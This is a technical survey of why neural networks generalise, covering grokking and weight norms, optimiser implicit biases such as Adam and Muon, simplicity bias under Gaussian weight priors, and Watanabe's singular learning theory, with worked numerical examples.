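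However, each of these networks learned partly by distillation, copying the output probabilities of a "teacher" network that had already grokked the same operation modulo 113. Without a teacher, training with Adam and no weight decay did not produce grokking within 15,000 steps on 30% of the data. Distillation may have provided the guidance that usually comes from weight decay. Singh and colleagues also compare the final norm with the norm at the start of training, whereas the small-norm account is about how solutions that fit the same data compare. A network's weights can grow during training and still end up smaller than those of a memorising solution.

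Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, provide stronger evidence because their networks had no teacher. They trained on 40% of the pairs for arithmetic modulo 113, without weight decay, and traced the usual failure to grok to rounding errors. Cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, exponentiates the network's scores to get probabilities. Once every training answer is right, the easiest way to lower this loss is to scale up all the scores, which changes no prediction. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number below about 10^−7 to 1 leaves it at 1. When the right class's score exceeds the others by about 16, the computed loss is therefore exactly zero, the gradient for that class vanishes, and learning stops.

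Replacing the exponential with a function that grows more slowly avoids these errors. With that change alone, the networks grokked while their norms increased substantially. Prieto and colleagues also designed an optimiser, ⊥Grad, that removes the part of each gradient parallel to the weights. In its plain gradient-descent form, each step is perpendicular to the weight vector, so the norm cannot shrink. A transformer trained this way on subtraction reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps. They argue that weight decay helps mainly by preventing the scaling and the rounding errors it causes.

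These results rule out the claim that the norm must fall before a network can generalise. Defenders of small norms can reply that the direction of the weights matters, or equivalently the normalised margin, and not the raw norm. In a homogeneous network, multiplying all the weights by ten doesn't change any predicted class, so the raw norm carries no information about accuracy. Suppose the norm of a two-layer network doubles from 10 to 20 while the smallest lead of the right class over the others grows from 5 to 40. The normalised margin, which is this lead divided by the squared norm, then rises from 5/100 = 0.05 to 40/400 = 0.1, so the weights have become smaller relative to the margin.

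Theory supports this reply for linear classifiers. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that when some weights classify all the training data correctly, gradient descent on cross-entropy makes the norm of the weights grow without limit, while their direction converges to the one with the largest margin. The norm grows only like log t, which is about 14 after a million steps, and the direction converges correspondingly slowly. Weight decay can speed up the move to a large-margin solution. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) cites an earlier result that a network starting at a large scale α switches to such a solution after a time of order (log α)/λ.

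In modular addition, the largest margin is also linked to the right rule. According to Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, Morwani and colleagues proved that the largest-margin networks of one type consist entirely of Fourier neurons. The proof assumes training on every possible pair, so it doesn't show that a network trained on only some pairs will find this solution.

The reply removes the contradiction, but it weakens the original claim about where generalising solutions lie. If only direction matters, copies of a generalising solution exist at every distance from the origin. An isotropic Gaussian prior gives every direction the same probability, so it can favour large-margin directions only when fitting the data requires outputs of a certain size, which those directions reach with smaller weights. The growing norms in these experiments are compatible with a rising normalised margin but are not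 evidence of one.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's own experiments show that a network can keep changing after it has fitted the data, even when its loss is above zero and its norm is finite. They trained 20 networks on addition modulo 31 with weight decay and an optimiser that takes steps of a fixed length, however small the gradient. Between steps 4,500 and 12,000, every training answer stayed correct and the cross-entropy varied by less than 8%, while accuracy on new pairs rose from zero to above 90%. An answer is correct whenever its margin is positive, so the weights can change a lot while every training answer stays correct.

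With squared error, scaling up the weights makes the outputs overshoot their targets, so the reply about direction doesn't apply. Prieto and colleagues cite three papers in which shallow networks grokked with squared error and no regularisation, including one on polynomial regression by Tanishq Kumar and colleagues (2024). This conflicts with Boursier and colleagues, who write that, to the best of their knowledge, grokking cannot occur in regression without weight decay. A network can apparently also improve late because it is still learning useful features while it removes the last of its training error, before any drift along the solution set begins.

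### Small in which norm?

So far "small" has meant a small sum of squares, but other measures of size select other solutions. For example, suppose a linear classifier with weights (a, b) has one training example, the input (2, 1) with label +1. The norm determines which weights satisfying 2a + b = 1 are smallest, and therefore which classes they assign to new inputs.

| Norm | Definition | Smallest solution | Class of (1, −1.5) | Class of (1, −3) | Methods biased towards it |
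|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | \|a\| + \|b\| | (0.5, 0) | + | + | Coordinate descent |
| L2 | √(a² + b²) | (0.4, 0.2) | + | − | Gradient descent |
| Maximum | Larger of \|a\| and \|b\| | (1/3, 1/3) | − | − | Sign descent, Adam |

The L1 norm favours sparse solutions, which use few inputs, while the maximum norm favours solutions that use all inputs equally. An optimiser can have the same biases, depending on how the size of its steps is measured. In this example the downhill direction is always (2, 1). If the weights start at zero, gradient descent moves along this direction and keeps them in the ratio 2:1. Coordinate descent changes only the weight with the steepest slope, which is a. Sign descent changes every weight by the same amount, so a and b stay equal. Adam behaves similarly because it divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size.

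Muon is a newer optimiser for large language models. In its ideal form, it replaces all the singular values of a layer's gradient matrix with 1, so the step is equally large in every direction the gradient covers. This biases training towards weight matrices with a small spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) established such biases for linear classifiers with several classes.

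Gronich and Vardi extended the results for Adam and Muon to smooth homogeneous networks. If the learning rate decays, the direction of the weights converges and the margin stays positive, then the limit is a stationary point of the problem of maximising the margin in the optimiser's norm, though not necessarily the largest margin. They tested this on two-layer networks trained to classify 2,048 MNIST digits as odd or even. Gradient descent reached the largest L2 margin, Adam and a version of sign descent reached the largest maximum-norm margins, and Muon reached the largest spectral margin. The same pattern appeared with ordinary ReLU activations, which the theory does not fully cover. They leave open when a deliberate choice of optimiser would improve generalisation.

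Small details of an algorithm can change its bias. In *From Spectral to Frobenius*, Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) studied the practical version of Muon, which uses an approximate calculation and adds a constant, normally 10^−7, to prevent division by zero. Late in training, the gradient becomes much smaller than this constant. Dividing by the gradient's size plus the constant is then almost the same as dividing by the constant alone, so each update becomes an ordinary gradient step. They prove that practical Muon therefore ends at the largest L2 margin in linear classification. In a matrix version of the example above, the ratio of the two weights approached 2, as for gradient descent, instead of the ideal Muon's 1. Without the constant, five rounds of the approximation gave a ratio between 5/9 and 3/4, which matches neither norm.

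Adam has a similar constant, and earlier work that let it dominate also found an L2 bias. Gronich and Vardi leave the constant out because it is usually negligible in practice. All these results describe the limit of very long training, and real training may stop well before the limiting behaviour appears.

Weight decay doesn't always mean an L2 penalty either. AdamW shrinks the weights directly, in a step separate from Adam's rescaled gradient update. According to Gronich and Vardi, Xie and Li showed in 2024 that if AdamW converges, it reaches a stationary point of the loss under a limit on the size of the largest weight. Many grokking experiments use AdamW, so their success with weight decay is not clear evidence for a small L2 norm or the corresponding Gaussian prior.

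The architecture matters as well as the optimiser. Suppose each coefficient in the example is a product of two weights, a = u₁v₁ and b = u₂v₂. For a given a, the smallest possible u₁² + v₁² is 2|a|, so the smallest sum of all four squares is 2(|a| + |b|). An L2 penalty on these weights therefore selects the L1 solution (0.5, 0). Boursier and colleagues likewise find that grokking promotes sparse solutions in such "diagonal" networks.

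The quantity |a| + |b| is also this network's path norm, which is the sum, over all paths from an input to an output, of the absolute value of the product of the weights along each path. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive factor and dividing the next layer's by the same factor does not change it. In the two-weight network f(x) = abx, for example, the path norm is 1 at every solution of ab = 1, while the L2 norm can be arbitrarily large. Neyshabur and colleagues based an optimiser, path-SGD, on this norm in 2015.

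### When the smallest solution is the wrong one

The minimum-norm solution is wrong when the true rule has a larger norm than another solution that fits the data, as in the three-weight example when the rule is y = 3x₁. The choice of units can also make the minimum-norm solution wrong. In the example with 2a + b = 1, the first input contributes 80% of the minimum-L2 solution's output. If we measure that input in units ten times as large, its value falls from 2 to 0.2 and the condition becomes 0.2a + b = 1. The first input then contributes only 4% of the output, although the data contain the same information.

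If the training labels are noisy, all weights that fit them exactly reproduce the noise, including the smallest such weights. Only a penalty strong enough to stop the network from fitting the labels exactly can avoid this.

A small norm can also be a poor substitute for the property that people actually want. The two-by-two table with rows (2, 4) and (3, ?) has rank one if the missing number is 6. A model that stores the four entries directly, with an L2 penalty, fills the gap with 0. A model that multiplies two matrices, with an L2 penalty on both, minimises the sum of the table's singular values, called the nuclear norm. If the missing number is x, between 0 and 6, the square of this norm is

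29 + x² + 2(12 − 2x) = x² − 4x + 53,

which is smallest at x = 2. The smallest solution therefore has rank two and gives the wrong answer. In Boursier and colleagues' larger table, the same penalty did recover the truth. There the network saw about 200 entries of a table that 111 numbers determine, whereas the small table has three known entries and three numbers to determine.

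## What does an isotropic Gaussian prior favour?

What an isotropic Gaussian prior favours depends on which functions typical draws compute, because almost all of its probability lies far from its peak at zero. Let P(f) be the probability that a classifier with weights drawn from the prior gives the same label as the function f on every input. The p in Buzaglo and colleagues' bound is P(f) for the target function.

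### How often random weights produce each function

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis estimated P(f) by drawing weights and counting how often each function appeared (*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, 2018). Their network had seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2^128 possible functions, about 3.4 × 10^38, and the network can express almost all of them. If all were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly not produce the same function twice.

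In fact, some functions came up again and again. The probability of the r-th most common function was close to

1 / (r · ln 2^128), or about 1 / (88.7r),

which gives 1.1% for the most common one. If this formula also holds for functions too rare to sample, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude.

Every high-probability function had low complexity. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured complexity by writing each function's 128 outputs as a string of bits and applying a Lempel–Ziv measure, which is low for strings that compress well, such as 128 zeros, and high for typical random strings, which hardly compress at all. The tendency of random weights to produce simple functions far more often than complex ones is called simplicity bias.

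Suppose a single neuron has n inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if the weighted sum w·x is positive and 0 otherwise. Let T be the number of input combinations for which it outputs 1. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) proved in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* that, under an isotropic Gaussian prior on w, every value of T from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1 has the same probability, 2^−n.

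The case of two inputs shows why. Suppose the first weight is the larger in size:

| Signs of the weights | Output on (0,0) | (1,0) | (0,1) | (1,1) | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −, − | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −, + | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| +, − | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| +, + | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The four sign patterns are equally likely, and each gives a different T. The general proof shows that the same is true of the 2ⁿ sign patterns of n weights, whatever the sizes of the weights.

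With seven inputs, only one function has T = 0, so it has the whole 1/128 probability. Seven functions share the 1/128 for T = 1, and far more share the 1/128 for each value of T near 64. The neuron therefore favours lopsided functions, which give nearly every input the same answer. In infinitely wide networks, this preference strengthens with each added ReLU layer.

Lopsided functions are simple, but they are of little use for separating two equally common classes. For such tasks, how the prior distributes probability among functions with the same T matters more. Mingard and colleagues often found a further bias towards simplicity among these functions, but it was weaker for uniformly distributed weights than for Gaussian ones.

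### A bound that links frequency to complexity

Valle Pérez and colleagues explain simplicity bias with a bound that Dingle and colleagues derived in 2018 for a wide range of input–output maps:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

Here K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. If a = 1, ten extra bits of complexity reduce the upper bound on P(f) by a factor of 1,024.

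The bound holds because a common function has a short description, so a complex function cannot be common. Suppose a short program can list all of a network's functions from most to least probable. A function with probability 1/1,000 must be among the first 1,000 on the list, since the probabilities cannot add up to more than one. Its position can be given in about ten bits, so its complexity is at most about ten bits plus the length of the program.

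The bound has several limits, most of which Mingard and colleagues point out. The proof is for true Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute, and nobody fully understands why computable substitutes such as Lempel–Ziv work so well. The result is also only an upper bound on each function's probability, so a network that gave every function the same tiny probability would satisfy it without any simplicity bias. Because the bound depends only weakly on the architecture, it does little to explain why one network generalises better than another.

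How quickly P(f) falls with complexity matters because the number of functions of complexity K grows like 2^K. If P(f) falls like 2^−K, each level of complexity has about the same total probability. If it falls only like 2^(−0.9K), functions of complexity 120 are together 1,024 times as likely as those of complexity 20. A prior can thus favour each simple function over each complex one and still produce mostly complex functions.

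### When the bias weakens

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* tests this by varying the strength of the bias. The experiments used the tanh activation, which maps every number into the range from −1 to 1. ReLU networks are unsuitable because, without bias terms, multiplying all their weights by a positive number doesn't change the predicted classes, so the variance of the Gaussian prior has no effect on P(f). When the standard deviation σ of the weights is large, deep tanh networks enter a chaotic regime, in which successive layers move similar inputs further apart.

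For ten-layer tanh networks with seven yes-or-no inputs and σ = 1, the total probability was spread almost evenly over levels of complexity. At σ = 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but complex functions outnumbered them by so much that typical draws were complex. After training on 64 of the 128 input combinations, the σ = 8 networks made many more mistakes on the other 64 than the σ = 1 networks did when the target was simple. Both did badly when the target was very complex. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, tanh networks also generalised worse as σ increased.

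However, σ also sets the size of the starting weights, and as in Peleg and Hein's experiment, this can affect accuracy even when the prior over functions barely changes. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-9, an image network, on CIFAR-10 from starting weights of different sizes. The network used batch normalisation, which rescales its internal signals and should cancel most of the effect of weight size on its initial predictions. With SGD at a low learning rate, test accuracy still fell from 85.0% for the smallest starting weights to 58.6% for the largest, while training accuracy stayed above 99.5%. A well-tuned version of SGD removed the difference and reached 94.2% test accuracy.

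The results for tanh networks on images may therefore partly reflect training. The evidence from yes-or-no functions is stronger, because the predictions based on the prior held there at both values of σ.

The architecture affects simplicity bias more than the Gaussian shape does. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) drew random weights for many architectures and measured how quickly the outputs varied across a grid of inputs. ReLU networks computed smooth, simple functions at every depth and weight size tested. With tanh or sine activations, the functions became much more complex as depth or weight size grew. Layer normalisation removed the effect of weight size, and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low at any depth.

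Teney and colleagues drew the weights uniformly and got similar results with Gaussian and long-tailed distributions. Valle Pérez and colleagues also found very little difference between Gaussian and uniform weights. Sampling each weight independently from a distribution other than a Gaussian may therefore barely change the preference for simple functions.

Pakman and colleagues consider simplicity bias a better foundation than volume for explaining generalisation, because it can be defined from the network and its prior alone, without a test set. But simplicity bias helps only when the target is simple. Teney and colleagues report that architectures biased towards more complex functions can do better on some tasks, such as modular arithmetic.

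### The infinite-width limit

For very wide networks, the prior over functions has an exact formula. Take a network with one hidden layer of M neurons,

f(x) = (1/√M) · Σ vₘ · ReLU(uₘ·x),

and draw every weight from a standard normal distribution. The factor 1/√M stops the output from growing with the width. It is equivalent to giving the output weights a prior variance of 1/M, so the prior is isotropic within each layer but not across the whole network.

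The output is a sum of M independent random terms, and by the central limit theorem it becomes Gaussian as M grows. The outputs on any finite set of inputs become jointly Gaussian, which makes the random function a Gaussian process, as Neal showed in 1994. For two inputs at an angle θ to each other, the correlation between the outputs is

[sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ] / π.

The correlation between the network's outputs for two inputs is 0.88 when the inputs are 30 degrees apart, 0.32 at 90 degrees and zero at 180 degrees. So inputs that point in similar directions tend to get similar outputs, which is a mild form of simplicity bias.

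With Gaussian noise, the posterior also has an exact formula. Each prediction is a weighted sum of the training answers, with coefficients that depend only on these correlations and the noise level. Valle Pérez and colleagues used the limit to estimate prior probabilities for labelled sets of real images, where counting draws is infeasible. The approximation can be good even for small networks. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, the exact Gaussian-process posterior closely matched the results of training a much smaller network with SGD.

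Feature learning is the main thing lost in the limit. The correlations are fixed before the data arrive, so the posterior cannot learn that two photographs with very different pixels show the same kind of animal. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* suggests that feature learning is probably an important reason why neural networks do better than other methods on large datasets. If the network has several outputs, they also become independent of one another, which is similar to what made Guess and Check fail in very wide matrix products.

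Researchers have tried to recover some of what is lost. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) describes networks of finite width n through an expansion in powers of 1/n, which gives a series of increasingly complex theories. Kobialka and colleagues point to another limit, in which the width and the number of training examples grow together. In that limit, the weights develop complex correlations that adapt to the data.

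### Balanced layers

A Gaussian prior also distinguishes between weight settings that compute the same function. In the two-weight network f(x) = abx, suppose the data require ab = β. A square is never negative, so

(|a| − |b|)² ≥ 0, and therefore a² + b² ≥ 2|ab| = 2|β|.

This is the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means (AM–GM), applied to a² and b². The two sides are equal only when |a| = |b| = √|β|, so the prior density is highest where the two weights have equal size. Kobialka and colleagues call this balancedness. For β = 1 and τ = 1, the density at (1, 1) is about 2 × 10^21 times that at (10, 0.1). In this network, the balanced solutions are also the flattest.

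Kobialka and colleagues prove a related result for the whole posterior of a ReLU network without bias terms. If every weight has prior variance τ², and layer l has d_l weights, then

expected ‖W_l‖² − expected ‖W_{l+1}‖² = τ²(d_l − d_{l+1}),

where ‖W_l‖² is the sum of the layer's squared weights. For τ = 1 and layers of 200 and 50 weights, the expected sums before any data are 200 and 50. If the data raise the first to 210, the second must rise to 60. The reason is that scaling up any one layer by a small percentage has the same effect on the output, so the data push equally on the scale of every layer. Bias terms break this symmetry, mainly in the first and last layers.

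### One neuron spread over many copies

Wide networks have another kind of redundancy, because several hidden neurons can together compute the same function as one. Suppose a ReLU neuron has incoming weight 2 and outgoing weight 2, so it contributes 4x for positive x. Two neurons with weights (1, 1) and (√3, √3) contribute x and 3x, which also add up to 4x. The squared weights sum to 8 in both cases, so a Gaussian prior gives the two arrangements the same density. In general, we can replace a neuron with copies whose weights are √ρₘ times the originals, where ρₘ is copy m's share of the original squared norm. Any shares that add up to one leave both the function and the norm unchanged.

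Since the density is the same everywhere along this set, only volume determines which shares are typical. Kobialka and colleagues prove that the shares follow a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for proportions that add up to one. A larger value of its single parameter makes the shares more equal.

On the set itself, the parameter is ½. With ten copies, each share then averages 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.12, so a few copies usually account for most of the total. But a posterior also covers weights slightly off the set, and a neuron with larger weights has more room for small changes of direction. Counting this extra room raises the parameter to (p + 1)/2, where p is the number of inputs. With 99 inputs, the parameter is 50 and the standard deviation falls to 0.013, so the ten shares are almost equal.

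These results describe the neighbourhood of the minimum-norm solutions, but most posterior draws may lie far from it, as they did in the linear model with a million weights. Kobialka and colleagues assume that the posterior has substantial mass near these solutions, and acknowledge that the calculation does not determine the distribution of the weights over the whole posterior.

### Why single weights still look like prior draws

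Prior conformity, the finding that single weights in a wide network nearly keep their prior distribution, may seem hard to reconcile with a network that has learned something. Kobialka and colleagues explain it with a linear network of M hidden neurons,

f(x) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_M b_M) · x.

If the sum in brackets must equal β to fit the data, then by symmetry each product has an average of β/M. For β = 1, τ = 1 and M = 100, the two weights in each product have a correlation of only about 0.01. This is too weak to notice in a plot of the two weights, and each weight on its own has mean zero and almost exactly its prior variance, but the 100 products still add up to β. Because the effect of the data is spread over many weak correlations, a histogram of single weights shows little about whether a network generalises.

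Redundancy can also make the posterior easier to sample. In a small ReLU network, all the hidden neurons may output zero on the training inputs. The gradient then vanishes, and a sampler can get stuck. With one positive input and weights distributed symmetrically around zero, all M hidden neurons output zero with probability 2^−M, which is a quarter for two neurons and about one in a million for 20.

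Kobialka and colleagues benchmarked posterior sampling against an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained networks. The regression networks had about 700 weights and the image network had 76,106.

| Task | Measure | Ensemble | Posterior sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil noise | Error | 0.269 | 0.184 |
| Bike hire | Error | 0.253 | 0.262 |
| Concrete strength | Error | 0.297 | 0.270 |
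| Building energy | Error | 0.050 | 0.041 |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 82.2% | 82.7% |

Sampling also gave better probability estimates on all five tasks. On the airfoil data, ten sampling chains took about as much computing time as training 125 networks, and had roughly half the error (0.14 against 0.29). The chains started from trained networks, so the results depend on training as well as on the posterior. The benchmarks also do not compare the Gaussian prior with any other prior, so they are stronger evidence for sampling than for the Gaussian.

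### The case for the Gaussian

Kobialka and colleagues recommend the isotropic Gaussian, contrary to a common view that priors on individual weights are meaningless. They argue mainly that it fits the symmetries of the network. Exchanging two hidden neurons changes neither the function nor the Gaussian density. In the linear network above, rotating the vectors (a₁, …, a_M) and (b₁, …, b_M) together also leaves the function unchanged. The Gaussian is the only distribution that makes the weights independent and has the same density after every rotation.

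An isotropic Gaussian prior favours balanced weights. It gives the weights (1, 1) a higher density than (10, 0.1), even though the rescaling symmetry means that both give the same function. A prior that was invariant to rescaling would have infinite total mass. The Gaussian also gives every direction that the data don't constrain a known, finite width. This makes the posterior smoother and helps to explain why sampling works.

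Symmetry under exchanging neurons is a weak reason to prefer the Gaussian, because every prior that draws all weights independently from the same distribution has it. Among these priors, only the Gaussian is also unchanged by rotating the weights, but rotation generally changes the function a ReLU network computes. More importantly, a network's symmetries relate weight settings that compute the same function, so they cannot show that the Gaussian favours the right functions.

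### Tails that are too light

Coulson and Wells (2026), in *Minimaxity and Admissibility of Bayesian Neural Networks*, criticise the Gaussian prior for how it handles large outputs. They study the normal location model, in which we observe p numbers Y, each equal to an unknown mean plus standard normal noise, and estimate the vector of means, θ. The risk of an estimator δ is its expected squared error,

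R(θ, δ) = expected ‖δ(Y) − θ‖².

An estimator is minimax if no other estimator has a lower worst-case risk over all values of θ. The estimator that returns Y itself is minimax, and its risk is p for every θ. A minimax estimator can therefore have a risk below p for some θ, but never above p.

A Gaussian prior directly on θ fails this test. With prior variance 1, the posterior mean is Y/2, and its risk is p/4 + ‖θ‖²/4. For p = 5, the risk is 1.25 at θ = 0 but 26.25 when ‖θ‖ = 10, because the estimator shrinks large values far too much.

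Coulson and Wells take θ to be the output of a ReLU network at one fixed input. The network has d layers of weights, all with Gaussian priors of fixed variance. Once the hidden layers are known, the output is Gaussian with some variance V, and the posterior mean is (1 − ψ)Y, where ψ is the posterior average of 1/(1 + V). A large Y is evidence that V is large, so ψ falls as u = ‖Y‖² grows. They show in four steps that it falls too slowly:

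1. A formula called Stein's unbiased risk estimate gives the risk as p plus the expected value of uψ² − 2pψ − 4uψ′, where ψ′ is the rate at which ψ changes with u. Since ψ′ is never positive, this extra term is positive whenever uψ is above 2p.
2. The tails of the prior on θ fall off roughly like exp(−c‖θ‖^(2/d)) for some constant c. With such light tails, the posterior value of V grows only like u^(1−1/d).
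3. It follows that uψ grows at least as fast as u^(1/d), so it eventually passes 2p.
4. When θ is large, u is close to ‖θ‖² with high probability, so the risk exceeds p.

The estimator is therefore not minimax at any fixed depth and width. Extra width changes only the constants, but extra depth makes the tails heavier. Putting the rates from steps 2 and 3 into the formula in step 1 gives an excess risk of order u^(2/d − 1), where d is the number of layers. The excess grows in proportion to u with one layer, levels off with two, and eventually shrinks towards zero with three or more, so the failure is much less serious for deep networks. In simulations with three layers and p = 5, the risk ended above 5 for large θ. For p = 50 and p = 100, the risk's departures from p were much smaller relative to p.

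To repair the prior, Coulson and Wells treat the output variance V as unknown and give it a prior of its own, called a hyperprior. They choose a beta-prime distribution, with density proportional to

(1 + V)^−(p/2 − 1), for p ≥ 5.

For p = 5, V then exceeds 99 with probability 10%, so the prior allows for very large outputs. As u grows, uψ now levels off at 2(p − 2), just below the danger level of 2p. The resulting estimator is provably minimax and admissible, meaning that no other estimator does at least as well for every θ and better for some. In the simulations with p = 5, its risk was well below 5 near θ = 0, then rose to 5 and stayed there.

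A minimax estimator can still do worse than another estimator on some problems. The horseshoe prior suits vectors with mostly zero entries and could have a lower risk on them than the repaired prior, but its risk rose to about 7.5 when all five entries were equal and non-zero.

Coulson and Wells call the normal location model somewhat simplistic, but value it because it isolates the effect of the prior. Its main limitation here is that it has only one input, whereas generalisation depends on how the outputs at different inputs are related. With the hyperprior, the repaired estimator is the same for every depth and width, so the architecture no longer affects it.

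One way to apply the hyperprior is to vary only the last layer's variance from draw to draw. In a classifier without a final bias term, this multiplies all the scores by the same positive number, so the predicted class stays the same. The prior probability P(f) of every classification function, simple or complex, is therefore unchanged. Applied this way, the hyperprior can still improve estimates of large numerical outputs.

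## Does the choice of prior matter when data are plentiful?

In classical statistics, the prior matters less as data accumulate. The data eventually identify a single best setting of the weights, and the posterior concentrates there under any prior that gives the surrounding area some probability. An overparametrised network has no single best setting, so this argument fails. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes what happens instead.

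The theory uses the expected loss L(w), which averages over all possible examples, not only the training ones, so the solution set in this section is the set of weights with the lowest expected loss. If the network can match the source of the data exactly, all these weights make the same predictions and generalise. The remaining questions are where among them the posterior lies and how quickly its predictions approach the best possible ones.

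### How fast the prior probability shrinks

K(w) is the amount by which the expected loss at w exceeds its minimum. The central quantity is the prior probability that K(w) is below a small number e. In an example with two weights, a and b, each has a uniform prior between −1 and 1.

If K = a² + b², the only solution is (0, 0). The weights with K below e form a disc of radius √e and area πe. The square has area 4, so the probability is πe/4.

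If K = a²b², which is the squared error of f(x) = abx when the right answer is always zero and x = 1, the solution set consists of both axes. Let s = √e. In the quarter of the square where both weights are positive, the condition is ab < s. The area of that region is s, from the part where a < s, plus the integral of s/a from s to 1, which is s · ln(1/s). The other quarters are the same, so the probability is

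√e · (1 + ½ ln(1/e)).

For e = one in a million, this is 0.0079, about 10,000 times the probability in the first example.

Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, gives the general form. As e shrinks, the probability is proportional to

e^λ · (ln 1/e)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. The first example has λ = 1 and m = 1, and the second has λ = ½ and m = 2. In a regular model, which has one solution and positive curvature in every direction, λ is half the number of weights.

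A theorem by Heisuke Hironaka makes λ computable in principle. Near any solution, some change of coordinates turns K into a product of even powers u₁^(2k₁) · u₂^(2k₂) · …, and the prior density into a positive factor times |u₁|^h₁ · |u₂|^h₂ · …. Each coordinate with k above zero gives a value (h + 1)/(2k). The smallest of these values is λ, and m is the number of coordinates that share it. For a²b² with a uniform prior, both coordinates have k = 1 and h = 0, so both give ½.

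### The evidence expansion

The evidence is the average likelihood of the training data over draws from the prior. With n examples, weights whose excess loss is K have a likelihood lower by a factor of about e^(−nK), so only weights with K up to about 1/n contribute much. The evidence is therefore roughly the likelihood at a solution times the prior probability that K is below 1/n. Taking the negative logarithm gives Watanabe's expansion,

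−log evidence = n·Lₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term,

where Lₙ(w₀) is the average training loss at a solution w₀. The bounded term is random but does not grow with n. For a million examples, the two middle terms add up to 13.8 in the first example and 4.3 in the second.

The expansion can also be used to predict generalisation. The expected loss of the posterior-averaged prediction on the next example equals the expected rise in the negative log evidence when that example is added to the training set. Adding it raises λ log n by about λ/n, so the expected excess loss is about λ/n.

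For networks with one hidden layer, Watanabe, in *Algebraic Information Geometry for Learning Machines with Singularities*, proved an upper limit on λ. Suppose the network has M inputs, N outputs and K hidden neurons, of which the true rule needs only K₀. Under any prior that is positive everywhere,

λ ≤ ½ [ K₀(M + N + 1) + (K − K₀) · min(M + 1, N) ].

With 100 inputs, one output and 1,000 hidden neurons, the network has 102,000 weights, counting one threshold per hidden neuron. If the rule needs five neurons, λ is at most 752.5, compared with 51,000 for a regular model of that size. The bound is half of 1,505, which is nearly the same as the number of weights that had to take particular values in Buzaglo and colleagues' example (1,500). Both calculations count only the weights that the rule constrains.

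### Why most priors share the same coefficient

If the ratio of two prior densities stays between 1/c and c everywhere, the logarithms of the evidence under the two priors differ by at most ln c, however many examples there are. The choice between the priors can therefore change only the bounded term. The theory assumes that the weights lie in a bounded region, where any two smooth, positive densities satisfy this condition. Gaussians of different widths and heavy-tailed priors with a smooth, positive density therefore all have the same λ. *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis* (2025) relies on the same fact to compute coefficients without specifying a prior.

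With such a prior, the posterior concentrates on the parts of the solution set where λ is smallest. For example, the network f(x) = ab²x with a target of zero has K = a²b⁴ at x = 1. The solutions are again the two axes, but the low-loss strip has a width of order e^(1/2) around the line a = 0 and e^(1/4) around the line b = 0. With enough data, the posterior concentrates in the wider strip, around b = 0, under any smooth positive prior.

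Outweighing the prior can take a lot of data. The relevant e is about 1/n, so the advantage of the wider strip grows only like n^(1/4). If the prior density is 100 times as high around a = 0, it takes about 100 million examples for the wider strip around the other line to offset this.

Real networks also have regions where the loss is low but not minimal. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, divides the weights into regions and shows that the posterior favours the one with the smallest value of

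n × (lowest loss in the region) + (λ of the region) × log n.

As the number of examples n grows, the posterior can jump from a simple region with a slightly higher loss to a more complex region with a lower one. Watanabe points out that the region the posterior favours is not always the one that predicts best. Suppose region A has an excess loss of 0.01 and λ = 10, while region B has no excess loss and λ = 100. The posterior stays in A until n reaches about 104,000. But the expected excess loss is 0.01 + 10/n in A and 100/n in B, so B predicts better beyond 9,000 examples. With 50,000 examples, the posterior is still in A, where the expected excess loss is 0.0102, about five times the 0.002 it would be in B.

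The prior could move the posterior to B at 50,000 examples, but it would have to favour B over A by a further factor of e^474. If B is a regular region, λ = 100 means that the data constrain 200 weights there, and a prior density about 11 times as high for each of them would supply that factor. The "bounded" term stays bounded as n grows, but it can increase with the number of constrained weights, so in a large network it may be comparable to λ log n at any realistic amount of data.

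### Priors that vanish: the Jeffreys prior

The argument about ratios fails if a prior density is zero or infinite somewhere on the solution set. With one weight and K = w², a density proportional to |w|^h makes the probability that K is below e proportional to e^((h+1)/2), so λ = (h+1)/2. A uniform density (h = 0) gives λ = ½, a density that vanishes at the solution (h = 1) gives λ = 1, and one that diverges there (h = −½) gives λ = ¼.

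The Jeffreys prior is the best-known prior that vanishes in this way. Its density is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the model's predicted probabilities change when the weights change slightly. Statisticians often treat the Jeffreys prior as neutral because it does not depend on the choice of coordinates for the weights, so it avoids the problem that made curvature an unreliable measure of flatness. But the determinant is zero wherever the weights can change slightly in some direction without affecting the predictions, so the prior vanishes at redundant weights.

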